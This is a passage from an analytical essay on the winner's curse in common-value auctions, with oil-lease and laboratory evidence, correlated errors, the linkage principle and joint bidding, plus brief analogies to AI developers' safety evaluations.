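Profits fall along with the curse. A company earns money in these auctions only because it knows something its rivals don't, and at ρ = 1 it has no such private information. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage* describes it as a general principle that profits come from private information rather than accurate information. At ρ = 1, every company bids its full estimate, V + C, and the winner breaks even on average. On any one tract, though, the winner gains or loses the full shared error, which has a standard deviation of $20 million.

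So under a flat prior, bidders who share most of their error should hardly shade their bids. This conclusion assumes that they had no idea what the tract was worth before estimating it, which is rarely true of oil companies.

### Shrinking for the shared error

Suppose instead that the companies know from experience that tracts like this one are worth μ on average, with a variance of τ². A very high estimate is suspicious in itself, because good tracts are rare and errors are common. A rational company therefore moves its estimate toward μ, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage.

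Rivals' bids help with only part of this. Each bid depends on a signal, and each signal is V + C plus a private error. A company that saw every rival's signal could average the private errors away and pin down V + C, but the signals contain nothing that would separate V from C. For that it has only its prior knowledge of how much each of them varies:

E[V | V + C = t] = μ + τ²/(τ² + σ_C²) · (t – μ).

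If t is 30 above μ and the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ_C²) is 0.8, the company should expect V to be 24 above μ. The fraction doesn't depend on the number of bidders.

The second-price bid includes the same fraction. With Y again standing for the highest rival signal,

v(x, x) = μ + τ²/(τ² + σ_C²) · (E[V + C | X_i = x, Y = x] – μ).

The company first estimates V + C, assuming its signal ties for the highest. It then shrinks that estimate toward μ to allow for the shared error, which it would have to do even if it had no rivals.

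Suppose tracts are worth $100 million on average, with a standard deviation of $30 million, and σ is $20 million as before. One of three companies estimates that a tract is worth $130 million. The table shows what the tract is worth on average, depending on what else is known.

| ρ | Own estimate only | Own estimate, and it was the highest of three | A very large number of estimates that average $130 million |
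|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120.8 million | $110.7 million | $130.0 million |
| 0.5 | $120.8 million | $113.5 million | $124.5 million |
| 0.9 | $120.8 million | $117.3 million | $121.4 million |
| 1 | $120.8 million | $120.8 million | $120.8 million |

The variance of the company's total error is the same at every ρ, so the company always shrinks an estimate of $130 million to $120.8 million. Learning that it has won should lower this by another $10.1 million if errors are independent, but by only $3.5 million if 90 percent of the variance is shared (ρ = 0.9). Agreement among companies is also weaker evidence when errors are shared. If a large group of companies has an average estimate of $130 million, that average can be trusted completely when errors are independent, but at ρ = 0.9 it supports a figure only $0.6 million higher than one company would reach alone.

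Changing the auction format doesn't help either. Bidders in an English auction learn more about V + C than bidders who submit sealed bids, but when ρ is 0.5, even a company that knew V + C exactly would still be uncertain about V, with a standard deviation of $12.8 million.

The GIRO actuaries solved for an equilibrium between two insurers that have already shrunk their estimates in this way. Each charges the average cost, plus a flat loading, plus a fixed multiple of the difference between its own estimate and the average. The equilibrium multiple is 2/(3 – ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the estimates. When the estimates are unrelated, the multiple is two-thirds, so an insurer passes on only £67 of every extra £100 of estimated cost. It does this because, when a policy looks cheap to insure, it has probably underestimated the cost relative to its rival. At a correlation of 0.9, the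 multiple is 0.95 and the flat loading has fallen by more than half. As the correlation approaches 1, each insurer charges what it expects the claims to cost. Competition no longer gives either of them a reason to be cautious, so only the earlier shrinkage protects them if their shared data are wrong.

Shrinkage also makes the bidders' errors look more correlated. Winkler and Brooks measure error from the value a bidder expects, which already includes any shrinkage. Bidders who all shrink toward the same μ will all underestimate an exceptionally good tract, even if their measurement errors were independent. In the $100 million example with ρ = 0, the errors in the companies' shrunken estimates have a correlation of 0.31. Estimating ρ from companies' final valuations would therefore overstate how much their evidence overlapped.

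### The effective number of independent estimates

People who combine forecasts or expert opinions usually describe shared error in another way. The average of n estimates has an error variance of

σ² · (1 + (n – 1)ρ)/n.

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The n correlated estimates are therefore as accurate, when averaged, as a smaller number of independent ones:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n – 1)ρ).

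Five estimates with an error correlation of ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.67 independent ones. The effective number of independent estimates, n_eff, stays below 1/ρ however many estimates there are, so a thousand estimates at ρ = 0.5 are worth less than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind for normally distributed errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low".

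*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine language models that judged the same set of about a thousand items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. A separate calculation that doesn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16. All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling for panels of this kind, showing that adding judges cannot increase the independent evidence without limit as long as their errors remain positively correlated.

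Replacing n with n_eff understates the winner's curse. With five bidders and ρ = 0.5, the average excess is 0.82σ. In that case n_eff is 1.67, and even two independent bidders would have an average excess of only 0.56σ. The discrepancy grows with the number of bidders.

| Bidders, with ρ = 0.5 | Effective number of estimates | Average excess of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.40σ |
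| 5 | 1.67 | 0.82σ |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.09σ |
| 50 | 1.96 | 1.59σ |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.77σ |

The effective number measures how accurate the average estimate is, and as bidders are added, the shared error soon accounts for most of the error in that average. The winner's curse depends on how far the highest estimate is above the others. Only private errors affect that gap, and each new bidder adds another one. Going from 10 bidders to 100 therefore makes the winner's estimate much more misleading, even though it adds almost nothing to what the group knows.

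### Replacing private error or adding to it

The claim that shared error weakens the curse assumes that σ stays the same, so that more shared error means less private error. This would happen if three companies stopped running their own surveys and bought one of equal quality from the same contractor. If half the error variance then became shared, the average excess would fall from $16.9 million to $12.0 million, and each company would be as accurate as before.

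The companies might instead keep their own surveys, each with a private error of $20 million, and also start using the same flawed estimate of future oil prices, which adds a shared error of $20 million. The error correlation is again 0.5, but the private errors have not changed, so the highest estimate is still $16.9 million too high on average. Each company's total error has risen to $28.3 million, and a company that knows this should now shrink an estimate of $130 million to $115.9 million, rather than to $120.8 million as before.

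| | Total error σ | Shared error | Private error | ρ | Average excess, three companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent surveys | $20.0 million | 0 | $20.0 million | 0 | $16.9 million |
| Shared error replaces private error | $20.0 million | $14.1 million | $14.1 million | 0.5 | $12.0 million |
| Shared error comes on top | $28.3 million | $20.0 million | $20.0 million | 0.5 | $16.9 million |

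The error correlation alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the curse. De Kluyver, Carraway and Pessemier (1985), in *Evaluating correlated outcomes and sources of new information*, found a similar problem when calculating the value of new information with correlated outcomes. They reached different and sometimes contradictory conclusions depending on whether they held the correlation or the model's underlying parameters fixed, and they recommend that analysts state which one they hold fixed.

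Both cases could arise among AI developers. If several of them each switch from an in-house test to the same public benchmark, and it is of similar quality, shared error replaces private error. If they all keep their own tests but come to rely on the same mistaken assumption about how people will misuse a system, shared error is added to their private errors. In that second case, the most optimistic developer is as overoptimistic relative to the others as before, but all of them are less accurate.

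### A bidder who assumes independence

Suppose a company knows the size of its total error, $20 million, but wrongly believes that its rivals' errors are unrelated to its own, when the true correlation is 0.5. It will then make two mistakes that push its valuation in opposite directions.

The company infers too much from winning. In a first-price auction with three bidders and a flat prior, it will bid $30.1 million below its estimate when $21.3 million below would be best. If its two rivals bid correctly, it wins about 18 percent of the auctions instead of a third. It makes more on each tract it wins, so an observer who saw only those tracts might think it was bidding very shrewdly. But its average profit per auction falls from $3.1 million to about $2.5 million, which makes this a fairly cheap mistake.

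It also reads too much into agreement. Suppose it learns the estimates of four rivals, and the average of all five is $130 million. With the same prior as before (mean $100 million, standard deviation $30 million), it will value the tract at $127.6 million, with a standard deviation of $8.6 million. It should value the tract at $123.7 million, with a standard deviation of $13.8 million. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) shows that the best combined estimate is quite sensitive to dependence between the sources. People in laboratory experiments also often read too much into agreement.

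If a company learns only that it outbid everyone, assuming that its errors are independent of the other bidders' errors makes it too cautious. If it can see that the others are nearly as optimistic as it is, the same assumption can make it too bold.

Avoiding these mistakes takes two kinds of data. A company can measure its total error, σ, by comparing its past estimates with what the tracts turned out to be worth, but this doesn't show how much of the error its rivals shared. The scatter of different companies' estimates of the same tract shows only the private part, σ√(1 – ρ), because the shared error moves all the estimates together. A company that relied on the scatter alone would correct properly for winning but make no allowance for the shared error. The twelve widely scattered bids on the Texas tract in 1968 suggest that the companies' private errors were large, but they don't show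 whether all twelve companies had overestimated the price of oil.

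## Public evidence, private evidence and pooled estimates

Suppose the government has its own estimate of a tract's value and publishes it before the sale. All the companies will use it, so they will all share its error. Milgrom and Weber nevertheless proved that publishing raises the average price. Each company can then rely less on its own estimate, which weakens the winner's curse.

### How published evidence raises the price

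In the earlier second-price auction, two companies estimated a tract's value at $110 million and $100 million. Each bid its estimate, and the winner expected to make $5 million. Suppose the errors in their estimates are independent, with a standard deviation of $20 million.

Now the government publishes an estimate that is as accurate as either company's and has its own independent error. Each company still bids what the tract would be worth if its rival had the same estimate, which is now the average of three numbers, with its own estimate counted twice. If the government's estimate is $90 million, the bids are $103.3 million and $96.7 million, and the winner pays $96.7 million for a tract worth $100 million on average. If the government's estimate is $120 million, the winner pays $106.7 million for a tract worth $110 million on average. Publishing lowers the price in the first case and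 raises it in the second, but the winner's expected profit falls to $3.3 million in both.

For tracts that are really worth $100 million, the averages are as follows.

| Typical error of the published estimate | Average price | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing published | $88.7 million | $11.3 million |
| $20 million | $92.5 million | $7.5 million |
| $10 million | $96.2 million | $3.8 million |
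| 0 | $100 million | 0 |

Publishing makes the companies' errors more alike but also makes each company more accurate. When the published estimate and a company's own estimate each have an error of $20 million, the company's best guess is the average of the two. That guess contains half of each error, which is $10 million of private error and $10 million of shared error. The error correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, while the total error falls from $20 million to $14.1 million. The higher of the two companies' guesses is $5.6 million too high on average, compared with $11.3 million for the higher of their original estimates.

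Milgrom and Weber prove that publishing the seller's evidence never lowers the average price in first-price, second-price and English auctions, as long as the evidence is affiliated with the value and the bidders' signals. They also prove that no other reporting policy, such as publishing only good news or a vague summary, yields a higher average price than publishing everything. After any partial report, the remaining evidence is still affiliated with the value, so publishing that too would not lower the average price. And if bidders know that the seller publishes only good news, they will treat silence as a bad sign.

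Economists call the reason for these results the linkage principle. As Levin puts it in his lecture notes, the average price is higher when the winner's payment depends on more information. In a first-price auction, a company with a high estimate can try to pay what a less optimistic company would pay by bidding as if its estimate were lower. This saves it less if the price also depends on a published estimate, which is probably high too. The winner's payment therefore rises more steeply with its own estimate. A company with the lowest possible estimate would expect to pay the same amount with or without the published estimate, so a steeper rise from there means a higher price on average. The principle also explains why sellers earn different amounts in the three auction formats. The price depends only on the winner's estimate in a first-price auction, but it also depends on the best rival's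 estimate in a second-price auction and on every loser's estimate in an English one.

The theorems assume that bidders are risk-neutral, believe the seller, have equally good information and already allow for the winner probably having overestimated the value. Laboratory experiments have tested what happens when bidders don't make that allowance. When bidders are risk-averse, evidence that resolves only part of the uncertainty can make some of them willing to pay less.

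In *The value of information in a sealed-bid auction* (1982), Milgrom and Weber found that publishing the seller's evidence can instead lower the price when it complements what a better-informed bidder knows. Suppose a tract is worth $100 million if one company's private survey matches a rock sample held by the government, and nothing if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely. Before the government publishes the sample, the survey is useless, so the company and its uninformed rival both bid $50 million. Afterwards the company knows what the tract is worth, but its rival still knows only the odds and has to bid cautiously. The average price in a first-price auction falls to $25 million.

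### Evidence that a rival also has

Suppose two companies with estimates of $110 million and $100 million are bidding for a tract, and a third company joins with only a copy of the $110 million estimate. To win a second-price auction, the third company has to outbid the company with the original, and it then pays that company's bid of $110 million for a tract worth only $105 million on average. Milgrom and Weber's Theorem 7 shows that a bidder in this position has no profitable strategy. The most optimistic company bids as if the next-highest estimate were equal to its own, but that estimate is usually lower, so anyone who outbids that company without new evidence pays too much.

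In a first-price auction, the company with the original survey also loses its profit. If two companies have the same information and one expects to profit from its bid, the other can bid slightly more and take most of that profit, so in equilibrium neither expects to make any. A third company with a less accurate survey could still make money if nobody else has seen it. Milgrom and Weber take such results to suggest that a bidder's profit depends more on whether its information is private than on how accurate it is.

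The oil leases provide some evidence for this. In *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (1988), Hendricks and Porter studied tracts next to known deposits in the Gulf of Mexico. Companies that already held a neighbouring lease had drilling results from it, while the others had only seismic surveys and whatever production they could observe. The neighbours captured about 44 percent of the tracts' value on average, and the other bidders roughly broke even. The other bidders lost money on tracts where no neighbour bid, as expected if a neighbour's decision not to bid suggests that the tract is poor. In *Competitive Bidding and Proprietary Information*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Webber had already derived zero profit for bidders who face a better-informed rival.

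But profits were not significantly lower on tracts with several informed neighbours than on tracts with one, although competition between neighbours should have removed most of the profit. Of the 74 tracts with more than one neighbour, only 17 drew bids from more than one. Hendricks and Porter think the neighbours coordinated their bids, which was legal at the time. Private information was valuable in these auctions, and it seems to have lost its value when several companies had it only if those companies competed.

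### Keeping evidence back

*Information Revelation in Auctions* (Benoît and Dubra, 2004) gives an example of what a bidder loses by disclosing its information. A tract is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $100 million, and only one of two companies knows the exact value. In a first-price auction, that company bids half the value and its rival bids a random amount up to $50 million. The informed company makes $16.7 million on average. If it publishes what it knows, both companies bid the full value and it makes nothing, so it keeps quiet whether its news is good or bad.

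This silence breaks down if the tract is worth slightly more to the informed company, perhaps because it owns the land next door. The company then gains by publishing very bad news, which lowers its rival's bid and lets it buy the tract cheaply. The rival will therefore take silence to mean that the news is not very bad. That gives the company a reason to publish moderately bad news too, then progressively better news, until it publishes nearly everything it knows. It would have been better off if it could have committed to silence.

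Benoît and Dubra assume that the company can prove what it publishes and that its rival knows it has something to publish. They also show that the result depends on the auction's rules. In a second-price version of the same example, the company still keeps its information to itself. The ordinary common-value model gives bidders a reason to be secretive, but competition does not always make them so.

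AI developers might have a similar reason to keep evidence private. Evidence that a certain kind of system is safe would encourage rivals to release theirs, so a developer that wants to be first could gain by withholding it. Evidence of danger would discourage rivals, but it might also count against the developer's own system. A developer that cares only about whether releases go well has no such reason to withhold either kind.

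### Joint bids for oil leases

Oil companies could also pool their estimates and submit a single bid. DeBrock and Smith (1982), in *Joint Bidding, Information Pooling, and the Performance of Petroleum Lease Auctions*, modelled twenty companies that form joint ventures of equal size. Each venture averages its members' estimates, whose errors are independent, and bids in a first-price auction. In the model, only 15 percent of tracts are worth developing. They obtained these results for poorly explored areas.

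| Companies in each venture | Number of bids | Chance that a leased tract is worth developing | Government's share of potential value | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 74% | 72% | 19% |
| 2 | 10 | 85% | 80% | 17% |
| 5 | 4 | 93% | 85% | 14% |
| 10 | 2 | 96% | 82% | 18% |

Potential value here means what the tracts would yield if companies explored only those worth developing. Pooling reduces the number of bidders, but the ventures know more and bid closer to what they think a tract is worth. The government does best with about four or five ventures, and even with two it gets more than when all twenty companies bid alone. In the version published under the same title, DeBrock and Smith (1983) concluded more cautiously that joint bidding raises the total value and in most cases does not significantly reduce the government's share of it.

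They cited as evidence for the model that among tracts sold before 1970, 44 percent of those won by joint ventures eventually reached production, compared with 35 percent of those won by single companies. This is weak support, because the ventures may have bid on better tracts. Hendricks and Porter, in *Joint Bidding in Federal OCS Auctions* (1992), studied 2,510 tracts sold between 1954 and 1979 and found that ventures between large and small companies formed where bids were highest. Up to 1969, those ventures' winning bids averaged $5.1 million in 1972 dollars, compared with $2.3 million for large companies bidding alone.

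Those ventures also earned less than large companies did alone or with each other, even though the ventures' tracts were more valuable. Hendricks and Porter believe that most of the small partners did no exploration of their own and mainly contributed money. A large company preferred such partners because they would not use its data to bid against it elsewhere. If so, many joint bids pooled capital but used only one company's estimate, which makes them poor evidence of the effect of pooling estimates.

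Ventures among large companies are a better test, since each partner had expertise. Until 1973, these ventures' average bid was only slightly higher than the average bid of large companies bidding alone. Hendricks and Porter suspect that some of these ventures formed to reduce competition. An official told Congress in 1976 that merely discussing a joint bid could reveal which other tracts each partner planned to bid on.

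US policymakers had the same suspicion. In late 1975 the Department of the Interior barred the world's eight largest oil producers from bidding with each other for federal offshore leases, and Congress passed a similar ban that December. The rule still applies to companies that produce more than 1.6 million barrels a day worldwide, though the government can exempt them where costs are so high that nobody would otherwise explore (Code of Federal Regulations, *Restrictions on Joint Bidding*). The Federal Register (2026) lists BP, Chevron, Eni, Equinor, ExxonMobil, Shell and TotalEnergies as restricted from May to October 2026. These companies can still bid jointly with smaller ones.

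Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1986), in *Competition in Outer Shelf Oil and Gas Lease Auctions*, argued that the evidence did not support the ban. Across the Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969, winning joint bids were neither higher nor lower than winning solo bids, after allowing for tract quality, the number of bids and other differences. But because this comparison holds the number of bids fixed, it cannot detect the harm critics feared most, the loss of competing bids from companies that became partners. Mead and colleagues cite other studies in which joint bidding tended to increase the number of bids, because it allowed more companies to take part.

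The gain in accuracy came from combining estimates, which oil companies can't easily do without the joint bids that the ban restricted. If two companies shared all their estimates and then bid separately, they would have the same information, and neither would make a profit in a first-price auction. AI developers don't bid up a price when they act on the same evidence, so they don't face this obstacle, although antitrust law may limit what they can agree on.

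### Which errors pooling removes

DeBrock and Smith assumed independent errors, which makes pooling look as useful as possible. Suppose six companies each have a total error of $20 million and no prior opinion. The table compares the results when their errors are independent with the results when half of the error variance is shared.

| How the six companies bid | Error of each bidder's estimate, independent errors | Average excess of the highest, independent errors | Error of each bidder's estimate, half shared | Average excess of the highest, half shared |
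|---|---|---|---|---|
| alone | $20.0 million | $25.3 million | $20.0 million | $17.9 million |
| in three pairs | $14.1 million | $12.0 million | $17.3 million | $8.5 million |
| in two groups of three | $11.5 million | $6.5 million | $16.3 million | $4.6 million |
| as one group | $8.2 million | 0 | $15.3 million | 0 |

Pooling reduces the winner's curse by the same proportion in both cases, but it improves accuracy much less when errors are shared. The shared error of $14.1 million would remain no matter how many companies joined the group.

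To reduce the shared error, the group needs evidence from a source that doesn't have it. Three companies that pool estimates with half-shared errors have a combined error of $16.3 million. Adding a fourth company that used the same flawed survey lowers the error only to $15.8 million. Adding one estimate with an unrelated error of $20 million instead would lower it to $12.6 million, which is less than the group could reach by adding any number of companies with the same shared error.

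Pooling can even increase shared error if companies combine their conclusions instead of their evidence. Suppose ten companies have independent surveys, and each has already averaged its own result with the government's published estimate. Each survey has an error of $20 million, as does the government's estimate. If the companies now average their ten conclusions, the government's estimate gets half the total weight, and the error is $10.5 million. Averaging the ten surveys and the government's estimate equally would have reduced the error to $6.0 million. If the companies assumed that their conclusions were independent, they would believe the error was only $4.5 million. AI developers could make the same mistake by comparing overall safety judgments that all depend on one public benchmark.

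### Acting on common evidence

A published evaluation can justify a bolder decision, just as the government's estimate justified higher bids. If developers rely on it partly in place of their own noisier tests, their risk estimates will vary less by chance, and the most optimistic developer will need to correct its estimate less. That developer could then reasonably set a lower release threshold, but only after allowing for the evaluation's own error.

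In the earlier shrinkage example, a company with an estimate of $130 million should have valued the tract at $120.8 million. The same is true if the estimate is published and nobody has other evidence. If all the companies treat it as exact, they will bid $130 million, and the winner will lose $9.2 million on average. Correcting for the winner's curse would not help, because the companies all have the same estimate. Developers that took a favourable evaluation at face value would likewise all overestimate how safe it was to release, and none would seem more optimistic than the others.

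## Whether people, companies and language models correct for winning

The theory so far assumes that bidders allow for what winning reveals about their own estimates. Most people fail to do this when they first bid in laboratory common-value auctions, and practice only partly corrects the mistake. Oil companies seem to have done better. Experiments on belief formation have also found nearly the opposite mistake, in which people treat several reports from one source as independent confirmation.

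### Laboratory auctions with known errors

Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, review a series of first-price auctions, first reported in 1986, in which they set the size of the estimation errors. In each round a computer drew the object's value from a known range, then gave every bidder a private signal that was equally likely to fall anywhere within ε of that value. Everyone knew ε. After each round the bidders saw all the bids, the signals behind them and the true value. Bidders started with some cash, and anyone who lost it all had to stop.

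With n bidders, the highest signal in this design exceeds the object's value by an average of (n – 1)/(n + 1) times ε, which is 60 percent of ε with four bidders and 75 percent with seven. Except near the ends of the range, the equilibrium bid is close to the bidder's signal minus ε, regardless of n. With four bidders, on average, 60 percent of this reduction only prevents a loss and the other 40 percent is profit. A bidder who subtracts ε can never lose money, because the object is always worth at least the signal minus ε. The experimenters calculated this safe bid for their subjects.

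| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Equilibrium prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners, first nine auctions | –$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, groups of 6–7 | –$0.54 | $4.82 |

Among the beginners, 82 percent of winning bids were higher than the object's average value given that the bidder held the highest signal, and 40 percent of the subjects went bankrupt. The two experienced rows describe the same people, who made money in small groups and lost a little in large ones. Predicted profit was $2.66 lower in the large groups, and their actual profit should have fallen by about as much if they had kept the same discount. It fell by $4.86, so they probably bid more aggressively against more rivals. They seem to have learned a discount that worked in small groups without learning why it was needed.

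In some auctions the experimenters announced the lowest signal to everyone. Milgrom and Weber's theorem implies that this should raise the average price. It did in the small groups, but in the large groups it lowered the price, apparently because the low signal led bidders who had been paying too much to bid less.

Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1999), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, proved that the theoretical benchmark with which these results were compared in the announced-signal auctions is not an equilibrium. Under the supposed equilibrium rule, the person with the lowest signal bids exactly that signal, never wins and earns nothing. If everyone else follows the rule, she can make a profit on average by bidding more. But she cannot settle on a fixed higher bid, because her rivals know her signal and could work out the bid, then go just above it whenever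 the object was worth having. In equilibrium she has to randomise. Cox and colleagues recommend announcing an extra, randomly drawn signal instead, which works like the government's estimate in the earlier oil example and keeps the bidders in symmetric positions.

Their proof undermines the claim that public information raised prices by less than theory predicts. It doesn't affect the finding that prices rose in small groups and fell in large ones, because that finding doesn't depend on a benchmark. Cox and colleagues also ran significance tests on the experienced bidders' ordinary auctions and generally found no significant winner's curse in groups of either size, with only limited evidence of one in the large groups. The average loss of 54 cents is weak evidence of a winner's curse, though the beginners' losses are much stronger evidence.

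### Identical data, different estimates

Kagel and Levin's subjects had different signals because the computer gave them different numbers. In the first laboratory demonstration of the winner's curse, which Kagel and Levin describe, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) showed every bidder the same jars of coins and paper clips and auctioned the jars' value. The bidders were MBA students at Boston University, and each jar was worth $8.00. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so winners lost an average of about $2.

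In the error model, the students had a shared error of –$2.87. The typical student thought the jars were worth much less than they were, which should have protected the students. But their private errors, together with some careless bidding, were large enough to outweigh the shared error. However, a handful of wildly high bids strongly influenced the average, and the students got no feedback between auctions.

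Charness, Levin and Schmeidler (2019), in *An experimental study of estimation and bidding in common-value auctions with public information*, studied the same situation with numbers. All the subjects saw the same table. Each row held several numbers and a value that the experimenters had calculated from them by a rule they did not reveal. The last row lacked a value. Subjects estimated the missing value, then bid for it in a second-price auction.

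Charness and colleagues observed a strong winner's curse in this auction, although no bidder had private data. If sharing data meant sharing errors, all the estimates would have been equal and the curse would have vanished. The researchers attribute it to the spread of the estimates and to poorly chosen bids. Koch and Penczynski, discussing an earlier version of the experiment, point out that its design separates these two causes and that both matter.

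The estimates fitted k-nearest neighbours, a simple model that predicts a missing value by averaging the values of the k most similar cases. An invented table shows how people who reason this way can disagree.

| First number | Second number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 70 |
| 2 | 7 | 70 |
| 8 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 6 | ? |

Someone who relies only on the most similar row, the first, estimates 40. Averaging the two most similar rows gives 55, and averaging the three most similar gives 60. All three methods are defensible, and the table doesn't show which is best. If each person bids her estimate, the one who used three rows wins because of how she read the data.

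The error correlation ρ therefore depends on how similarly people interpret data as well as on how much data they share. Anything misleading in the table is part of the shared error, but differences in how people read the table are private errors. The average excess of the highest estimate is proportional to √(1 – ρ), so common data weaken the curse only to the extent that people also interpret them alike. In the earlier example of the government's published estimate, every company received a finished number and gave it the same weight. If the government had published the raw data behind that number instead, the companies' estimates could have been much further apart.

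A bidder should take her rivals into account even when they have no evidence she lacks. If several competent people study the same table and one of them arrives at a much higher figure, she has probably misread it. The exception is a bidder who has really discovered the hidden rule. She should trust her own answer, but a bidder who mistakenly believes she has discovered the rule will feel much the same.

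Charness and colleagues found that people bid somewhat less when they were less sure of their estimates. The effect was tiny with the jars, where a student whose range of plausible values was a dollar wider bid about 3 cents less.

Identical evidence does not guarantee that AI developers will reach similar estimates, but the size of the effect may differ for them. These subjects were guessing at an arbitrary rule, while a developer's safety team can compare methods, consult outsiders and argue about an interpretation for weeks before anyone acts. If teams follow the same conventions for interpreting a test, their estimates might vary very little, and most of their error would then be shared.

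### Ignoring what rivals' choices reveal

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, suggest that people who know their estimates are noisy still overbid because, although they predict others' actions correctly, they underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A single parameter, χ, measures the mistake. A player acts as if, with probability χ, her opponents' choices had nothing to do with their information. At χ = 0 she is fully rational, and at χ = 1 she learns nothing from what others do.

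In their example, a seller offers a used car for $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The seller knows which it is and will sell only a lemon, so a rational buyer refuses. A partly cursed buyer correctly expects the seller to agree half the time, but thinks a car the seller agrees to sell has a probability of χ/2 of being good. She therefore values it at $1,500χ and buys if χ is above two-thirds.

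In a second-price auction, the parameter changes the equilibrium bid from v(x, x), which supposes that the best rival has the same signal, to

(1 – χ) · v(x, x) + χ · E[V | X_i = x].

The first term contains the correct bid, and the second contains the estimate a bidder would make if she learned nothing from winning. In the earlier example of three oil companies with independent errors of $20 million, the correct bid was $6.5 million below the estimate. A company with χ = 0.5 would deduct half of that, and a fully cursed company would bid its whole estimate.

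Even fully cursed bidders don't always lose money. If three companies bid their estimates, the winner pays the second-highest, which is the middle one. That estimate is right on average, so the winner breaks even on average. With four companies the second-highest estimate is $5.9 million too high on average, and with seven it is $15.1 million too high. Eyster and Rabin prove more generally that, under a symmetry assumption, cursedness can produce average losses only with four or more bidders. With fewer bidders, it only reduces the winner's profit, which makes it harder to notice.

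Avery and Kagel (1997) tested whether people correct for winning in a second-price auction with two bidders. Each bidder saw a number between 1 and 4, and the object was worth the sum of the two numbers. In the symmetric equilibrium, a bidder who sees x bids 2x, as if her rival had seen the same number. A fully cursed bidder instead bids x + 2.5, adding the average number to her own.

*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) compares these rules with people's bids. Beginners' bids followed the line 1.13x + 2.64, and experienced subjects' bids followed 1.34x + 1.99.

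| Number seen | Equilibrium bid | Fully cursed bid | Beginners' average bid | Experienced subjects' average bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 3.77 | 3.33 |
| 2.5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.47 | 5.34 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 6.50 | 7.16 | 7.35 |

The beginners' line is statistically indistinguishable from the fully cursed rule and differs significantly from the equilibrium. The experienced subjects' line matches neither rule exactly but is closer to the cursed one. Fitting the formula for χ to the slopes gives about 0.87 for beginners and 0.66 for experienced subjects, and using the constants instead gives somewhat higher values. Across the experiments that Eyster and Rabin examined, any χ between 0 and 0.6 described behaviour better than full rationality did, with one exception.

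Cursed bidders in this auction bid too much on low numbers and too little on high ones. If both follow the cursed rule, the winner's profit is her own number minus 2.5, so she loses money whenever both numbers are below 2.5, which happens a quarter of the time. In equilibrium the winner never loses money. Georgalos, Gonçalves and colleagues (December 2025) sold a similar object in an ascending auction experiment. Their subjects also bid expected values, which pushed prices above equilibrium and left many winners with losses.

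In a second version of the Avery–Kagel auction, one bidder received a known bonus of 1 for winning. Equilibrium theory predicts that this bidder always wins, because even a small advantage makes the other bidder much more afraid of winning. Fully cursed bidding predicts a win about 78 percent of the time. The bidder with the bonus actually won 62 to 71 percent of the time, so the subjects reacted even less to the advantage than the cursed rule implies.

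Cohen and Li show that a theory can predict bids of x + 2.5 in this auction without assuming that bidders predict their rivals' behaviour perfectly, an odd assumption to make about people who never notice an expensive mistake. Their theory keeps the faulty inference but lets bidders hold many different expectations about what rivals will do. That makes it easier to apply to decisions that nobody gets to repeat. Cohen and Li point out that a company is sold only once and an offshore tract is auctioned only once, so the bidders have little chance to learn how their rivals behave.

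People also make this mistake when they have no rivals. In an experiment by Charness and Levin, people bid for a company against a card that stood in for its owner. The card showed the company's value to the owner, which was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. The company was worth 50% more to the buyer, and a bid succeeded only if it was at least as high as the number on the card. A bid of 60 wins companies worth an average of 30 to the owner and 45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses 15 on average. Every positive bid loses money on average, but people kept bidding. They mostly stopped making the mistake when the experimenters reduced the problem to two possible values and presented the choices as lotteries with the outcomes spelled out.

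This suggests that bidders have difficulty working out what would be true if their bid won. As a possible remedy, an organisation could ask its analysts to estimate the value assuming that every competitor had looked at the evidence and been less optimistic. Nobody has shown that this would work in a large company, but writing out the condition is close to what helped in the card experiment.

### Experience and the companies that have it

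Experts in one kind of auction do not necessarily recognize the winner's curse in another. Cohen and Li cite a 1989 experiment in which managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts at work, did no better than students. The managers had probably relied at work on rules of thumb that did not carry over to the laboratory. Similarly, Harrison and List (2007) found in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments* that experienced sports-card traders avoided the winner's curse when they bid in their usual role but often fell for it in an unfamiliar one.

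The 1989 experimenters concluded that the winner's curse is "likely to be strongest in the start-up ...". Judging the dangers of a new kind of AI system is closer to that phase than to bidding on highway contracts after many earlier bids. A developer's engineers may be excellent at building and testing systems but have no experience correcting for being the most optimistic of several developers.

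Oil companies had a long record to learn from. Economists have compared companies' bids on previously undrilled Gulf tracts with what the tracts turned out to be worth. Companies bid less than they expected the tracts to be worth, and they bid less aggressively when there were more than six potential bidders. Bids on those tracts were consistent with equilibrium. A model in which companies ignored what winning reveals did not fit the data.

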